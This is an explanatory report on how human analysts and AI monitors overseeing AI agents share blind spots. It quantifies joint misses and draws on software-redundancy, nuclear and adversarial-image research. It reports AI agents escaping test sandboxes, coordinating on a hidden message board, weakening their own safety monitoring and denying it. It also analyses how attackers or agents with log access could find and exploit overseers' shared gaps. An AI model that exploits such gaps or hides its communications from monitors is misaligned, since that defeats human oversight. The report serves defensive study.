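# Correlated blind spots when AI monitors depend on human-filtered observations

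## What an AI monitor sees, and who decides what it sees

An AI monitor is an AI system that examines activity and flags what looks harmful. Companies use monitors to check AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision, because agents do more in a day than people have time to review. But a monitor seldom observes events directly. It reads logs, reports and notes, and people have usually decided what those contain. The monitor may therefore miss whatever these people overlook. The company's two safeguards, the people and the monitor, then work more like one, and an attacker who knows what both miss can exploit it.

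### From event to verdict

A company might let an AI agent look after its servers. The agent edits configuration files, restarts services and moves backups. The servers automatically log part of this activity (such data is usually called telemetry), and simple rules turn some of the records into alerts. A human analyst reviews the alerts and leaves a short note on each. An AI monitor reads these logs and the analyst's notes, and gives each of the agent's sessions a suspicion score. The analyst and the monitor are both *overseers*, meaning anyone or anything that checks activity. The logs and the notes are *observation channels*, the routes by which facts about events reach an overseer.

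One night, during scheduled maintenance, the agent changes a setting so that every backup of the customer database also goes to a storage account outside the company. We set aside its reason for now.

The copying leaves no record, because months earlier an engineer choosing which logs the company would pay to keep left out the storage service's access log, which was huge and had never been used. The configuration log does record that the agent's account changed the backup policy, and when. The next morning a database administrator notices that the backup took twice as long as usual, blames the network and reports nothing. The policy change also triggers a low-priority alert. The analyst, with sixty alerts to get through, sees the agent's account and a maintenance window, writes "scheduled maintenance, expected" and closes the alert. The monitor reads the log entry and the analyst's note and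 gives the session a low score.

Every overseer has now failed to flag the same harmful event, which is called a *joint miss*. Three people had filtered the evidence before it reached the monitor: the engineer decided what to record, the administrator what to report, and the analyst what to examine and for how long. *Human-filtered observation* is evidence that reaches a monitor only through choices like these. Nobody in the story was especially careless, and sensible people make such choices routinely.

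A *shared blind spot* is a kind of event that two or more overseers all fail to detect, whereas a joint miss is a single event. One joint miss does not establish a shared blind spot, because two overseers with unrelated weaknesses will sometimes miss the same case by chance, at a rate determined by their individual miss rates. If the agent could redirect backups every night for a year without either overseer noticing, chance would no longer be a plausible explanation.

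### The people in front of the monitor

The analyst in this case works in a security operations centre, the team that watches an organisation's systems for attacks and investigates alerts. According to *Building a Security Operations Centre (SOC)*, guidance from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the team's job is to limit the damage from attacks that get past preventive defences. Its central tool takes in logs, compares them, applies rules and issues alerts, which analysts sort by urgency.

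Someone has to decide which logs go into a monitoring system. The NCSC devotes one of its guide's five sections to this decision and suggests using attack trees, diagrams that work back from an attacker's goal to the steps leading there. This is sensible advice, though a tree only identifies logs for attacks that someone thought to include. The Australian Signals Directorate (2025) likewise refers practitioners to separate guidance on which logs deserve priority. According to *Security monitoring technology overview*, a British government guide, the limits of such data include that there may be so much that it has to be cut down, and that it may not contain the evidence the monitoring is meant to find.

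A popular checklist can leave many organisations with the same gap in their monitoring. In *To SOC or not to SOC?*, an article for the NCSC, David S recalls that people responsible for risk often insisted on GPG13, an older British guide to monitoring, before a new service could go live. In some places monitoring became a box-ticking exercise, and as systems grew more varied, service owners had no incentive to look for risks that the guide left out. Two departments that followed GPG13 could have lacked the same logs even if they employed separate analysts and bought different software.

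Reports from people are a channel too. In *Secure Human Oversight of AI*, Ditz, Lazar and colleagues (2025) mapped how information moves around an AI system under human supervision, and counted user reports as an important signal in many applications. On their map, operating data goes from the AI system to the human staff, who pass it on to the supporting software, which sends back advice. Ditz and colleagues note that the data could just as well go straight to the software. The two layouts are much alike for their purpose of finding points of attack, but very different for blind spots, because in the mapped layout the software depends on what the staff hand over.

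These filters all contributed to a real incident. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill escaped from their isolated test machines and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An internal team had noticed an agent using an improvised message board in late May, as well as some forbidden internet access, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Yet the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know the board existed. Their repairs happened to wipe it, the tests resumed, and by 8 July the agents had built another. Some warnings did arrive but prompted too little action. A security tool raised an alert on 27 June, two weeks before the break-in, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

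OpenAI also had monitors that read its models' written reasoning. It ran them on many training runs and most of its internal coding work, but not on these tests, where the reasoning was also available to read. The company estimates that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate is probably too optimistic, because OpenAI made it after the fact and had used hindsight from the investigation to help its monitoring catch more of this behaviour.

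### Three causes of shared failure

Engineers use sensor fusion to combine readings from several instruments into an estimate more accurate than any one of them could give. An aircraft, for example, combines satellite positioning, motion sensors and air pressure. The gain in accuracy depends on the instruments making separate errors, so it is lost when two altimeters are connected to the same blocked tube and show the same wrong altitude.

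The related field in AI safety is scalable oversight, the study of how to supervise AI systems whose work people cannot fully check themselves. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) cites two standard definitions. Amodei and colleagues (2016) defined the problem as making good use of limited human supervision in training, while Bowman and colleagues (2022) defined it as supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the relevant skills. Under either definition, machines apply human judgement to more work than people could review alone, and they can spread human mistakes in the process. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists keeping oversight reliable even when the humans involved make systemic errors as a research frontier.

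The simplest way for overseers to fail together is to rely on the same incomplete evidence. In the running case, neither the analyst nor the monitor could see the copying because there was no storage log. A more capable monitor or a second analyst would not have helped much. At best, they might have become suspicious of one bland line about backup policy. The remedy is another source of evidence, such as a storage log or a record of traffic leaving the network.

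Overseers can also fail together because they learned from the same judgements. Suppose the company had trained its monitor on five years of alerts that its analysts had closed, and the analysts had marked nearly everything from maintenance windows as harmless. The monitor would learn to do the same. Even if the storage log were switched on and showed all the copying, the monitor might still let it through, because its training data labelled this sort of activity as normal. More logs would not fix this, because the monitor needs examples whose correct answers do not come from the analysts, such as attacks that the company stages on itself.

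Or one overseer may show *deference*, adopting another's verdict instead of judging the evidence. The analyst's note, "expected", led the monitor to lower its score. A busy analyst could likewise glance at a low score and close the alert. Research on automation has documented deference in humans for decades. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) summarise it in *Looks Fine to Me*, writing that people may defer to automated recommendations rather than seek or weigh information for themselves. The company can remedy this with little effort, at least on paper, by hiding each overseer's verdict from the other until both have committed to one.

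Because the remedies differ so much, a company needs to know what caused a joint miss, and experiments can help it find out. It can rerun the monitor on the same session without the analyst's notes. If the score jumps, deference was at least part of the cause. It can also stage the same action again with the missing log switched on. If the monitor catches the action, it had missed it before for lack of evidence. If neither change helps, the cause is probably the monitor's training or a limitation unrelated to the analysts. Causes can also combine, as in the running case, where the log was missing and the note was misleading. Removing only the note might then change nothing, and the company would wrongly conclude that deference was harmless.

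### What does not count as a shared blind spot

A weakness in only one overseer is a lesser problem. If the monitor cannot interpret commands in some unusual format but the analyst can, the company's safeguard still works because the analyst can catch what the monitor misses. The weakness becomes a shared blind spot only if the analyst cannot read the format either.

Collusion differs from a shared blind spot because it requires some form of coordination. A monitor that recognised the theft and kept quiet to help the agent would be colluding with it. The analyst and the monitor in the running case did not coordinate; they failed in the same way because of what they read. An investigator who checks them for secret messages or suspicious loyalty will find none and may wrongly declare them independent. The two problems can also occur together. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026)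 describes collusion across a population of agents as a pattern that no single participant can observe. If every overseer watches only one agent, the overseers share a blind spot for collusion among the agents.

The hardest distinction to draw is between a shared blind spot and a recorded event that is difficult to interpret. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) give three conditions for successful monitoring: the relevant information is available, the overseer notices it, and the overseer interprets it correctly. The relevant information was not available for the copying of the database. It was available for the policy change, and the analyst noticed the line but misinterpreted it.

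Dissanayake and colleagues produced the latter kind of failure in an experiment that asked 36 people to complete programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent sometimes delivered correct code, sometimes code with a defect that failed the automatic checks, and sometimes code with a silent defect that passed them. When a check failed visibly, participants readily identified the faulty output. They often missed the silent defects but were still highly confident. Some ran only generic tests and never generated the evidence that would have exposed the defect. Others had such evidence but misread it. Whenever a participant accepted a silent defect, both the person and the automatic check had missed it, though the researchers had arranged for the check to do so.

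Hard-to-read evidence becomes a shared blind spot when all overseers reliably misread the same kind of event. It isn't one if they sometimes get it right and would do so more often with more time or better training. The distinction is one of degree, but the company can still use it to decide where to spend its money. Extra logging would have done little for participants who already had the telling evidence in front of them.

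### Accident, intruder, agent

The agent may have redirected the backups because an outsider broke in and planted the instruction, because it was pursuing some aim of its own, or because it misunderstood a request for an off-site copy. The configuration log would contain the same line in all three cases, but each cause would test the monitoring gap differently.

Accidents can create gaps in the logs or happen within existing ones, though not by design. David S warns that logging can stop working without anyone noticing, and suggests that the system regularly inject a harmless marker into its own logs and raise an alarm if the marker doesn't appear within a set time. This detects a logging channel that has failed, but doesn't help with the storage log that the engineer never switched on.

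Intruders can look for the gap and strike there, so the overseers' average performance is a poor guide to their performance under attack. Ditz and colleagues name hostile governments and criminals seeking ransom as likely attackers of human oversight. They also consider insiders, in the extreme case someone who takes a job as an overseer in order to undermine safety. Such a person would not need to search for the blind spots, because they helped decide what the company records.

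The monitored AI works inside the systems that produce the evidence about it. Ditz and colleagues mention agents that try to evade oversight after an attacker has compromised them, but an agent can widen a gap in that evidence without any attacker. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reported that agents running on the company's models weakened its internal safety monitoring while carrying out tasks, and that one of them later denied it.

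## How to calculate the cost of failing together

A company adds a second overseer to catch harmful events that the first one misses. How well this works depends on how many events each overseer misses and how often they miss the same ones.

### Two overseers

Suppose the company in the running case stages a large number of harmful sessions and finds that its monitor misses 10% of them and its analyst misses 20%. If their misses are unrelated, the analyst also misses 20% of the sessions that the monitor missed, so both miss 2% of all the harmful sessions.

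Related misses take a little more work. Score each overseer 1 for a miss and 0 for a catch, and call the two miss rates p₁ and p₂. The product of the two scores is 1 only when both overseers miss, so its average over all harmful sessions is the joint-miss rate. Subtracting p₁p₂ from that rate gives the covariance of the scores, and dividing the covariance by both standard deviations gives the error correlation, r. A score that equals 1 with probability p has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)). Solving for the joint-miss rate gives:

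joint-miss rate = p₁p₂ + r · √(p₁(1 − p₁) · p₂(1 − p₂))

The first term is the overlap expected by chance, and the second is the extra overlap due to correlation. In the running example, the first term is 2% and the square root is 0.12, so each 0.1 of correlation adds 1.2 percentage points to the overlap.

| Error correlation | Harmful sessions both miss | Share of the monitor's misses that the analyst catches |
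|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0% | 80% |
| 0.1 | 3.2% | 68% |
| 0.3 | 5.6% | 44% |
| 0.5 | 8.0% | 20% |
| 0.67 | 10.0% | 0% |

The table stops at a correlation of 0.67 because two overseers can't jointly miss more than the better one misses alone. The joint-miss rate therefore can't exceed min(p₁, p₂), which is 10% here. At that limit, the analyst misses every session the monitor misses plus an equal number that the monitor catches, and these extra misses keep the correlation below 1. So a moderate-looking correlation can mean that the second overseer adds nothing. Correlation can also be negative if each overseer is good at what the other finds hard. The joint-miss rate then falls below 2%, to zero at best.

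*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) uses the same formula for pairs of AI models that judge whether claims are true. It calls the result false agreement, the share of false claims that both models accept. False agreement looks the same as two overseers correctly passing something harmless, so the company can't estimate it from ordinary traffic and needs events that it knows to be harmful. Gorbett and colleagues can, however, prove some shared errors without known answers by finding claims on which both models contradict themselves. The company also needs many known harmful events, because with 100 staged sessions it should expect two joint misses if the errors are independent and five or six if r is 0.3, and luck could easily create or hide that difference.

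### A different but weaker second opinion

Since correlated errors let more harmful sessions through, the company might look for an overseer whose errors correlate less with the monitor's. Suppose it can replace the analyst with a contractor whose correlation with the monitor is 0.15, half the analyst's, but who misses 40% of harmful sessions. The monitor and contractor would both miss 4% of harmful sessions by chance, and correlation adds 2.2 percentage points. The total is 6.2%, up from 5.6% with the analyst. To match the analyst's result, the contractor would need a correlation of about 0.11.

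Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 AI models from five families and found little benefit from pairing models from different families. They used a simple classifier called a probe to read each model's judgement from its internal activity. Errors correlated at 0.36 within a family and 0.26 across families, but the share of false claims that both models accepted was only slightly lower across families, at 8.9% compared with 9.8%. With a second type of probe, the correlation was also lower across families, but the share was slightly higher, at 8.9% compared with 8.4%. Two of the families contributed only one model each, and both models were less accurate, which made the cross-family pairs look worse. Without those families, the second type of probe gave 8.4% for both kinds of pair.

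Leniency can affect how often two models fail together more than whether they come from the same model family. When the researchers used the models' plain yes-or-no answers, both models in a pair accepted 30.2% of false claims. Much of this came from a tendency to answer yes, and the figure fell to 13.3% when the researchers moved the threshold so that the models answered yes only as often as the probes did. A company comparing two pairs of overseers should likewise check that one pair isn't just flagging more of everything.

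### What a larger panel is worth

With more than two overseers, it helps to ask how many independent judges would carry as much information as the panel does. Averaging k independent scores of equal variance divides the variance by k. If every pair of scores has correlation r, averaging only reduces the variance to (1 + (k − 1)r)/k of its original value. Setting this equal to 1/n and solving for n gives the effective number of votes:

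n = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

At a correlation of r = 0.3, two overseers count as 1.5 votes, nine as 2.6 and a hundred as 3.3. As the number of overseers, k, grows, the number of votes, n, approaches a ceiling of 1/r, so the company could not reach four votes by adding more overseers with the same correlation.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applied the formula to nine AI models from seven developers, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which newer models have since replaced. The models judged how two sentences relate, for instance whether one follows from the other, and Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, which makes the panel worth 2.2 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. When the panel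 was unanimous, it was wrong 9% of the time.

The effective number of votes measures how steady an average is, but it doesn't give the chance that every overseer misses an event. The effect of an extra overseer on missed events depends on how the company combines verdicts. If a single flag starts an investigation, another overseer can never increase the number of missed events, though it will probably add false alarms. If the company goes by majority vote, weaker overseers can outvote a better one. On another of Kohli's datasets, the panel scored 77.7%, while its best member scored 84.2% alone.

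### When some cases are hard for everyone

Overseers who have never communicated can still make correlated errors. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, proved this for N-version programming, in which separate teams each write a program to the same specification. The programs run side by side, and the system uses the majority's output. Engineers hoped that the teams would make unrelated mistakes.

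Eckhardt and Lee imagined the whole population of programmers who might take on the job. For every possible input, some share of them would write a program that fails on it. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, a review of this work, call that share the input's difficulty, d. Now pick two programmers at random. On any particular input, both programs fail with probability d², exactly as independence requires. But nobody knows which input will come next, so the overall rate is the average of d² across inputs, and

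average of d² = (average of d)² + variance of d

The first term on the right is the prediction from independence. The variance is positive unless every input is equally hard, which Eckhardt and Lee thought unlikely in most applications. When difficulty varies, separately written programs will fail together more often than independence predicts.

The same holds for overseers. Suppose 10% of harmful sessions are hard to catch, perhaps because they fall in maintenance windows, and each of two overseers has a 50% chance of missing a hard session and a 2% chance of missing any other. Each overseer then misses 6.8% of harmful sessions overall. If their misses were independent, both would miss the same session 0.46% of the time. The true rate is 0.9 × 0.02² + 0.1 × 0.5², or about 2.5%, more than five times as high. Nearly all of these joint misses are hard sessions. If one overseer misses a session,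 there is a 74% chance that it was hard, and the chance that the other misses it too rises from 6.8% to 37%.

By the earlier formula, these two overseers' errors have a correlation of 0.33, although neither has seen the other's verdict. A company that measures such a correlation between its analyst and its monitor can't conclude that one defers to the other. To test that, it would have to compare them on sessions of similar difficulty.

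Kohli attempted this kind of comparison by grouping items by how much people disagreed about them, then shuffling each model's errors within each group. Shuffling removes every link between the models except the difficulty that the groups capture. The correlation dropped from 0.39 to 0.06, so the models evidently share more than the difficulties people have. However, this method would not count an item as difficult if it is easy for people but hard for every model.

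Varying difficulty matters most when a designer relies on redundancy for extreme reliability. Eckhardt and Lee worked through a case in which the average program fails on two inputs in 10,000 and the designer wants a majority to fail less than once in a billion. If the programs failed independently, five would be enough. With the spread of difficulty they assumed, the designer needs 17, though they had to invent that spread because almost no data existed. They also showed that on an input that 60% of programmers would get wrong, each additional pair of programs makes a wrong majority more likely.

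### Deliberately different methods

Eckhardt and Lee drew both programs from one population, as if both teams worked in the same way. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, asked what happens if the teams have to use different methods, such as different programming languages or ways of testing. Each method then has its own difficulty for each input, d₁ and d₂, and the average rate of joint failure becomes

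average of d₁d₂ = (average of d₁)(average of d₂) + covariance of d₁ and d₂

Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative, so two different overseers can fail together less often than independence predicts. If the second overseer in the last example still missed 6.8% overall, but the tenth of sessions it found hard were all easy for the first, the two would jointly miss 0.23% of harmful sessions. That is half of what independence predicts and about a tenth of the earlier 2.5%. Littlewood, in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, derived a similar result for hardware, with operating environments in place of inputs.

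In their review, Littlewood and colleagues doubt that anyone could justify assuming a negative covariance in a real project. But they think different methods will nearly always differ somewhat in which inputs they are likely to fail on, so using two equally reliable methods should be safer than using one method twice. If the second method is much less reliable, two programs from the better method may be the safer pair, for the same reason that the company lost by hiring the contractor. A designer would need to know how often each method fails on each kind of input, and such figures seldom exist.

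A human analyst and an AI monitor clearly work differently, so it is plausible that they find different sessions hard. The only way to find out is to test people and models on the same cases.

### Twenty-seven programs for one job

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) is the best-known test of independence. Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two American universities each write a program from the same specification. The program reads simulated radar data and decides whether to launch a missile interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests, and each student got a different set so that the tests wouldn't remove the same faults from every program. Knight and Leveson then ran every program on a million random inputs and compared the results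 with those of a heavily tested reference program.

The programs were individually reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times the roughly 127 expected from their individual failure rates if failures were independent. That count was 100 standard deviations from the prediction, too far to attribute to chance. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

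Some shared mistakes were subtle. Four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in theory but goes wrong in borderline cases because computers round numbers. More than one student overlooked one of the two ways three points can form a straight line. Knight and Leveson blamed neither mistake on the specification. The students didn't pick them up from classmates either, because in the preliminary analysis every shared fault appeared at both universities.

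Redundancy still helped a great deal. The average program failed on about 700 inputs per million. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson give an average of about 40 per million for groups of three that decide by majority. If the programs had failed independently, that average would have been about one per million. A designer who assumed independence would have been right to use three programs but would have underestimated their failure rate by a factor of about 40. Littlewood and colleagues point out that, despite these averages, some groups of three were considerably less reliable than some single programs.

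Knight and Leveson wrote the reply because advocates of N-version programming had attacked the experiment for years. Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) and his former students John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph dismissed it as a small classroom exercise with inadequate testing and no proper development method. They cited a later UCLA experiment, in which there was only one pair of identical faults among the 82 the teams removed before accepting the programs.

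Knight and Leveson answered that identical faults were the wrong thing to count, because programs fail together whenever they go wrong on the same input. In their own experiment, faults in seemingly unrelated parts of the code had caused such failures. They found no sign that the UCLA group had tested for independence. The UCLA group's 64-page specification also prescribed algorithms and data structures, which left the teams less room to differ. In a later NASA-led experiment with 20 programs, researchers including Kelly again rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently.

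Knight and Leveson had the stronger argument about independence. Their critics had a point about scale, since the programs were only a few hundred lines long and most of the programmers had little professional experience. Knight and Leveson themselves said that their result might not extend to other programs. The dispute continued after the 1980s, and Cai, Lyu and Vouk still called the correlation of faults a debatable topic in *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming*. The dispute now matters in practice again. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), cost used to be a major obstacle to writing several versions, but people have started to experiment with the technique now that language models have made programs cheap.

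### Counting common causes

Engineers who assess pumps, valves and generators often do without a correlation. They estimate what fraction of a component's failures have a common cause, one fault or condition that makes several components fail at once. This fraction is the beta factor, β. If each of two backup pumps fails to start with probability q, common causes account for βq of that and separate faults for the remaining (1 − β)q. The chance that both pumps fail is then about

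βq + ((1 − β)q)²

With q at 1% and β at 10%, the probability that both pumps fail is 0.108%, compared with 0.01% if they failed independently. Nearly all of the 0.108% comes from the first term, which adding a third pump would not change.

The beta-factor model is crude. According to PTC's software manual *Common Cause Failure Models*, it covers only the failure of single components and of the whole group, so it can't represent a cause that disables two pumps out of three. Risk analysts for American nuclear plants mostly use finer models. *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes one that estimates separately how often a failure disables exactly two components, exactly three, and so on. In groups of two motor-driven pumps, about 1% of failures to start affect both pumps. The figure is 1.9% for failures with human causes,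 such as poor maintenance, and 3.5% for those with environmental causes, such as debris or heat.

It would be a mistake to apply the 1% to monitors. Eckhardt and Lee note that hardware engineers could often assume independent failures because components mostly fail by wearing out, each at its own pace. AI monitors don't wear out, and their failures are more like design faults. The nuclear industry also has decades of records to draw on, and even its rates are becoming harder to estimate because recent records contain so few common-cause events. Ma and colleagues count 164 in American plants from 1997 to 2001 but only 13 from 2017 to 2020.

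The idea of a common cause is still useful to the company. Suppose that one harmful session in 21 leaves no record, so the monitor and the analyst both miss it, and that their misses on all other sessions are unrelated. If their overall miss rates are still 10% and 20%, they jointly miss 5.6%, the same as with a correlation of 0.3. If the company then improves the monitor until it catches every session that leaves a record, the joint-miss rate falls only to 4.8%, and adding overseers who read the same logs cannot reduce it further. In the earlier example, where a tenth of the sessions were hard but not impossible to catch, a third overseer of the same kind would cut the joint-miss rate from 2.5% to about 1.25%.

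## Why an attacker makes average figures misleading

A joint-miss rate is an average over the harmful sessions that a company has staged. It predicts the company's losses if real harmful sessions resemble the staged ones, which may be roughly true of accidents. An attacker, however, chooses what to do and when. The argument against relying on the average is that overseers' misses cluster in certain kinds of event, and an attacker can learn something about which kinds these are and choose to act there. If so, a low average joint-miss rate gives little protection against an informed attacker.

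### A thousand methods

Suppose there are 1,000 ways to attack the company, and the monitor and the analyst each miss 50 of them. If their misses were unrelated, the number missed by both would average 2.5. Suppose instead that both miss the same 20, which is an error correlation of 0.37. An attacker who picks a method at random then gets past both of them 2% of the time. An attacker who knows the 20 methods gets past both every time, even though the average across all methods is still 2%.

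Many attackers will know more about one overseer than the other. Someone familiar with the monitor, perhaps because other companies use it, might know which 50 methods it misses but nothing about the analyst. The analyst also misses 20 of those 50, so an attacker who picks one of the 50 at random succeeds 40% of the time.

| What the attacker knows | Success rate if both miss 2.5 methods | Success rate if both miss 20 methods |
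|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.25% | 2% |
| The monitor's 50 misses | 5% | 40% |
| Every method that both miss | 100% | 100% |

The size of the overlap matters a great deal to the attacker who knows only the monitor, but not to the fully informed attacker, who needs only one method that works. If an attack has a 5% chance of success, it is worth the risk only if the gain from success is more than 19 times the loss from getting caught. At a 40% chance, the gain needs to be only more than 1.5 times the loss.

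### Averages depend on the mix of attacks

Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, applied the mathematics of separately written programs to a pair of intrusion detectors, programs that watch a network for signs of a break-in. The chance that both miss the next attack follows Littlewood and Miller's formula, with attacks in place of inputs. But Littlewood and Strigini point out that attackers control the mix of attacks, whereas the inputs to a program depend on how people use it. An attacker who knew how likely each detector was to miss each attack would always use the one most likely to get past both. A company using the detectors would then face that attack every time, and the average chance of a miss would be a poor guide to its losses.

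Nobody can measure a detector's miss rate for every conceivable attack. Littlewood and Strigini therefore recommend measuring it separately for each type of attack and for conditions such as heavy and light network traffic. Within each type, the joint-miss rate still cannot exceed the lower of the two miss rates. The invented figures below give the company's monitor and analyst the same overall miss rates as before, 10% and 20%.

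| Kind of session | Share of staged sessions | Monitor misses | Analyst misses | Both miss, if unrelated within the kind | Both miss, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| File copying | 60% | 2% | 28% | 0.6% | 2% |
| Account changes | 35% | 20% | 3% | 0.6% | 3% |
| Backup changes | 5% | 36% | 43% | 15.5% | 36% |
| All sessions | 100% | 10% | 20% | 1.3% | 4.1% |

On average, this pair misses less than the 2% that independence predicts, because in most sessions each overseer is good at what the other finds hard. Yet an attacker who sticks to backup changes gets past both 15.5% of the time, about 12 times the average, and possibly as often as 36%. The company could improve its average, and nothing else, by staging fewer backup changes. A breakdown by type would show where the company needs an overseer with different strengths. Littlewood and Strigini call this tailored diversity, meaning that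 each layer of defence should be strongest against whatever is most likely to get through the others.

Real detectors show this kind of clustering. *Harnessing Disagreement* (McDonnell, Singh and colleagues, 2026) compares two programs that rated the severity of 82,332 records of network traffic, a mix of normal activity and synthetic attacks. One program combined the votes of 500 decision trees, and the other compared each record with the most similar past ones. Each was wrong on just under 20% of records, and both were wrong on 13.4%. If their errors had been unrelated, both would have been wrong on only 3.8%. Their overall accuracy was almost identical, but the decision trees recognised 72% of the most severe attacks and the other program only 26%. These attacks made up 0.5% of the records, so this gap barely affected the averages.

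McDonnell and colleagues were mainly worried about systems that call in a person when two programs disagree. Their system rated 1,793 records as less severe than they were, and in 90.6% of these the programs had agreed with each other, so disagreement would not have alerted anyone. That share is high partly because the system took the more severe rating whenever the programs disagreed, which removed most of the other dangerous errors. If it had averaged the two programs' scores instead, there would have been more of these errors, and the programs would have agreed in about 41% of them. Because the two programs learned from the same data and used the same 30 features, the results are good evidence about similar machines but weaker evidence about a machine and a person.

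### What an attacker can find out

The company knows its own systems but not what an attacker will do, while the attacker knows its own plans but has to find out how the systems work. Littlewood and Strigini use the internet's 13 root name servers, which help computers find web addresses, to show how much the attacker's uncertainty can protect a defender. If each server has its own well-chosen password, breaking into all of them takes about 13 times the work of breaking into one. If they all have the same flaw, breaking into the other 12 takes almost no extra work. Similarly, an attacker has to study the monitor and the analyst separately if their blind spots are unrelated, but can learn about both by studying either one if they share the same blind spots.

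Attackers can learn about gaps from the oversight process itself. Ditz and colleagues say a company must keep past interventions and decision protocols confidential, among other information. They expect attackers to be especially interested in the data that passes from the AI system to its human overseers and then to their software. An outside attacker would have to intercept this data, but an AI agent with access to the company's logs might be able to read some of it directly.

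Trial and error is riskier for the attacker. In the thousand-method example, an attacker who tries methods one after another at random should expect about 47 flagged attempts before the first success. A company that investigates its flags would probably stop this attacker early. It has less protection if it doesn't investigate them, or if the attacker can experiment elsewhere, such as on a similar monitor. Littlewood and Strigini note that intruders who discover a hole may exploit it intensively until someone fixes it, so the rate of successful attacks before the discovery is a poor guide to the rate afterwards.

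An attacker can't practise on a copy of the analyst. A machine can stand in for the analyst only to the extent that the same things mislead both, which researchers have studied most closely with images.

### Images altered to mislead machines and people

Researchers can compute small changes to a photograph of a cat that make an image classifier, a program that labels pictures, call it a dog. The altered photograph often misleads other classifiers too, while people usually see a cat with some added noise. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, tested whether people are immune. They altered images to mislead ten classifiers at once, then showed each image to 38 people for 63 to 71 milliseconds and asked them to choose between two labels, such as cat and dog. As a control, the researchers flipped the alterations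 upside down before adding them, which keeps the same amount of noise but has almost no effect on classifiers.

People made more mistakes on the altered images than on the controls. When neither label was correct, they leaned towards the one the alteration was meant to suggest. The altered images also misled two classifiers that the researchers had not used to make them, between 57% and 89% of the time. But the alterations generally didn't fool people who could look for as long as they liked.

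Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, report a rise in errors of 4 to 9 percentage points under brief viewing. This probably isn't independent confirmation, since the experiment had the same design and the same number of people in every condition as the one in the other paper, and several researchers worked on both. Their other experiments were new and had no time limit. In each of three, about 390 people saw two versions of one picture with much smaller alterations, and chose the version that looked more like, say, a cat. They chose the version that classifiers scored as more cat-like about 4 to 6 percentage points more often than chance. In one experiment, with the smallest alterations, people chose as predicted on 52% of trials, compared with 85.3% for a classifier that wasn't used to make the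 images. A slight preference in a forced choice is also very different from a missed attack, and people seldom mislabelled the altered images when they saw them one at a time.

How much people and machines agree depends heavily on the test. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (2019) reported that people could reliably anticipate how a machine would label misleading images. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (2020) found that agreement fell to near chance when it controlled for details such as which images and labels people saw. It attributed much of the remaining agreement to educated guesses from superficial features such as colour.

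Later work found much larger effects with hardened classifiers, which developers train to withstand small alterations. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, showed people images for a fifth of a second and asked them to choose among nine categories. Alterations designed with hardened classifiers changed about 90% of people's answers. In a separate test, they steered 60% of answers to a category chosen in advance, where guessing would have matched it about 11% of the time. Alterations of the same size designed with ordinary classifiers had almost no effect. These people may not all have been mistaken, because a picture that most people see as a dog arguably does show a dog. Still, the result suggests that hardening a monitor might mostly remove failures that a person would have caught, so that a larger share of the remaining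 failures would also mislead the person.

*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to doubt this. The study generated 1,008 images, each designed to make two of four hardened classifiers disagree, and asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. Each classifier matched people's choices on about half the images aimed at it, whereas the majority choice of other people matched them at least 85% of the time. The four classifiers had to average about 50% because the two targeted by each image always gave opposite answers, but they did not have to score about the same as one another, and they did. Another 17 hardened classifiers that the images did not target agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. Much of what misleads a targeted classifier is therefore specific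 to that classifier.

People and AI systems may be more likely to share preferences than mistakes. *Visual Persuasion* (Cherep, M R and colleagues, 2026) used an AI judge to guide visible edits to pictures of hotels, houses, products and people. In comparisons between versions, human participants chose the final edited pictures 62% to 68% of the time and the originals about 30%. But many of the edits, such as warmer lighting or formal clothes, would plausibly appeal to anyone, and choosing a hotel is a very different task from detecting harm.

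For pictures, then, one machine's mistakes are a good guide to another's but usually a poor guide to a person's. An attacker facing two similar monitors can study one to learn about the other, but would need another way to learn about the analyst. None of these experiments tested people reading logs or reports, where the analyst and the monitor might share more mistakes.

### Acting in the gap, and what random inspection buys

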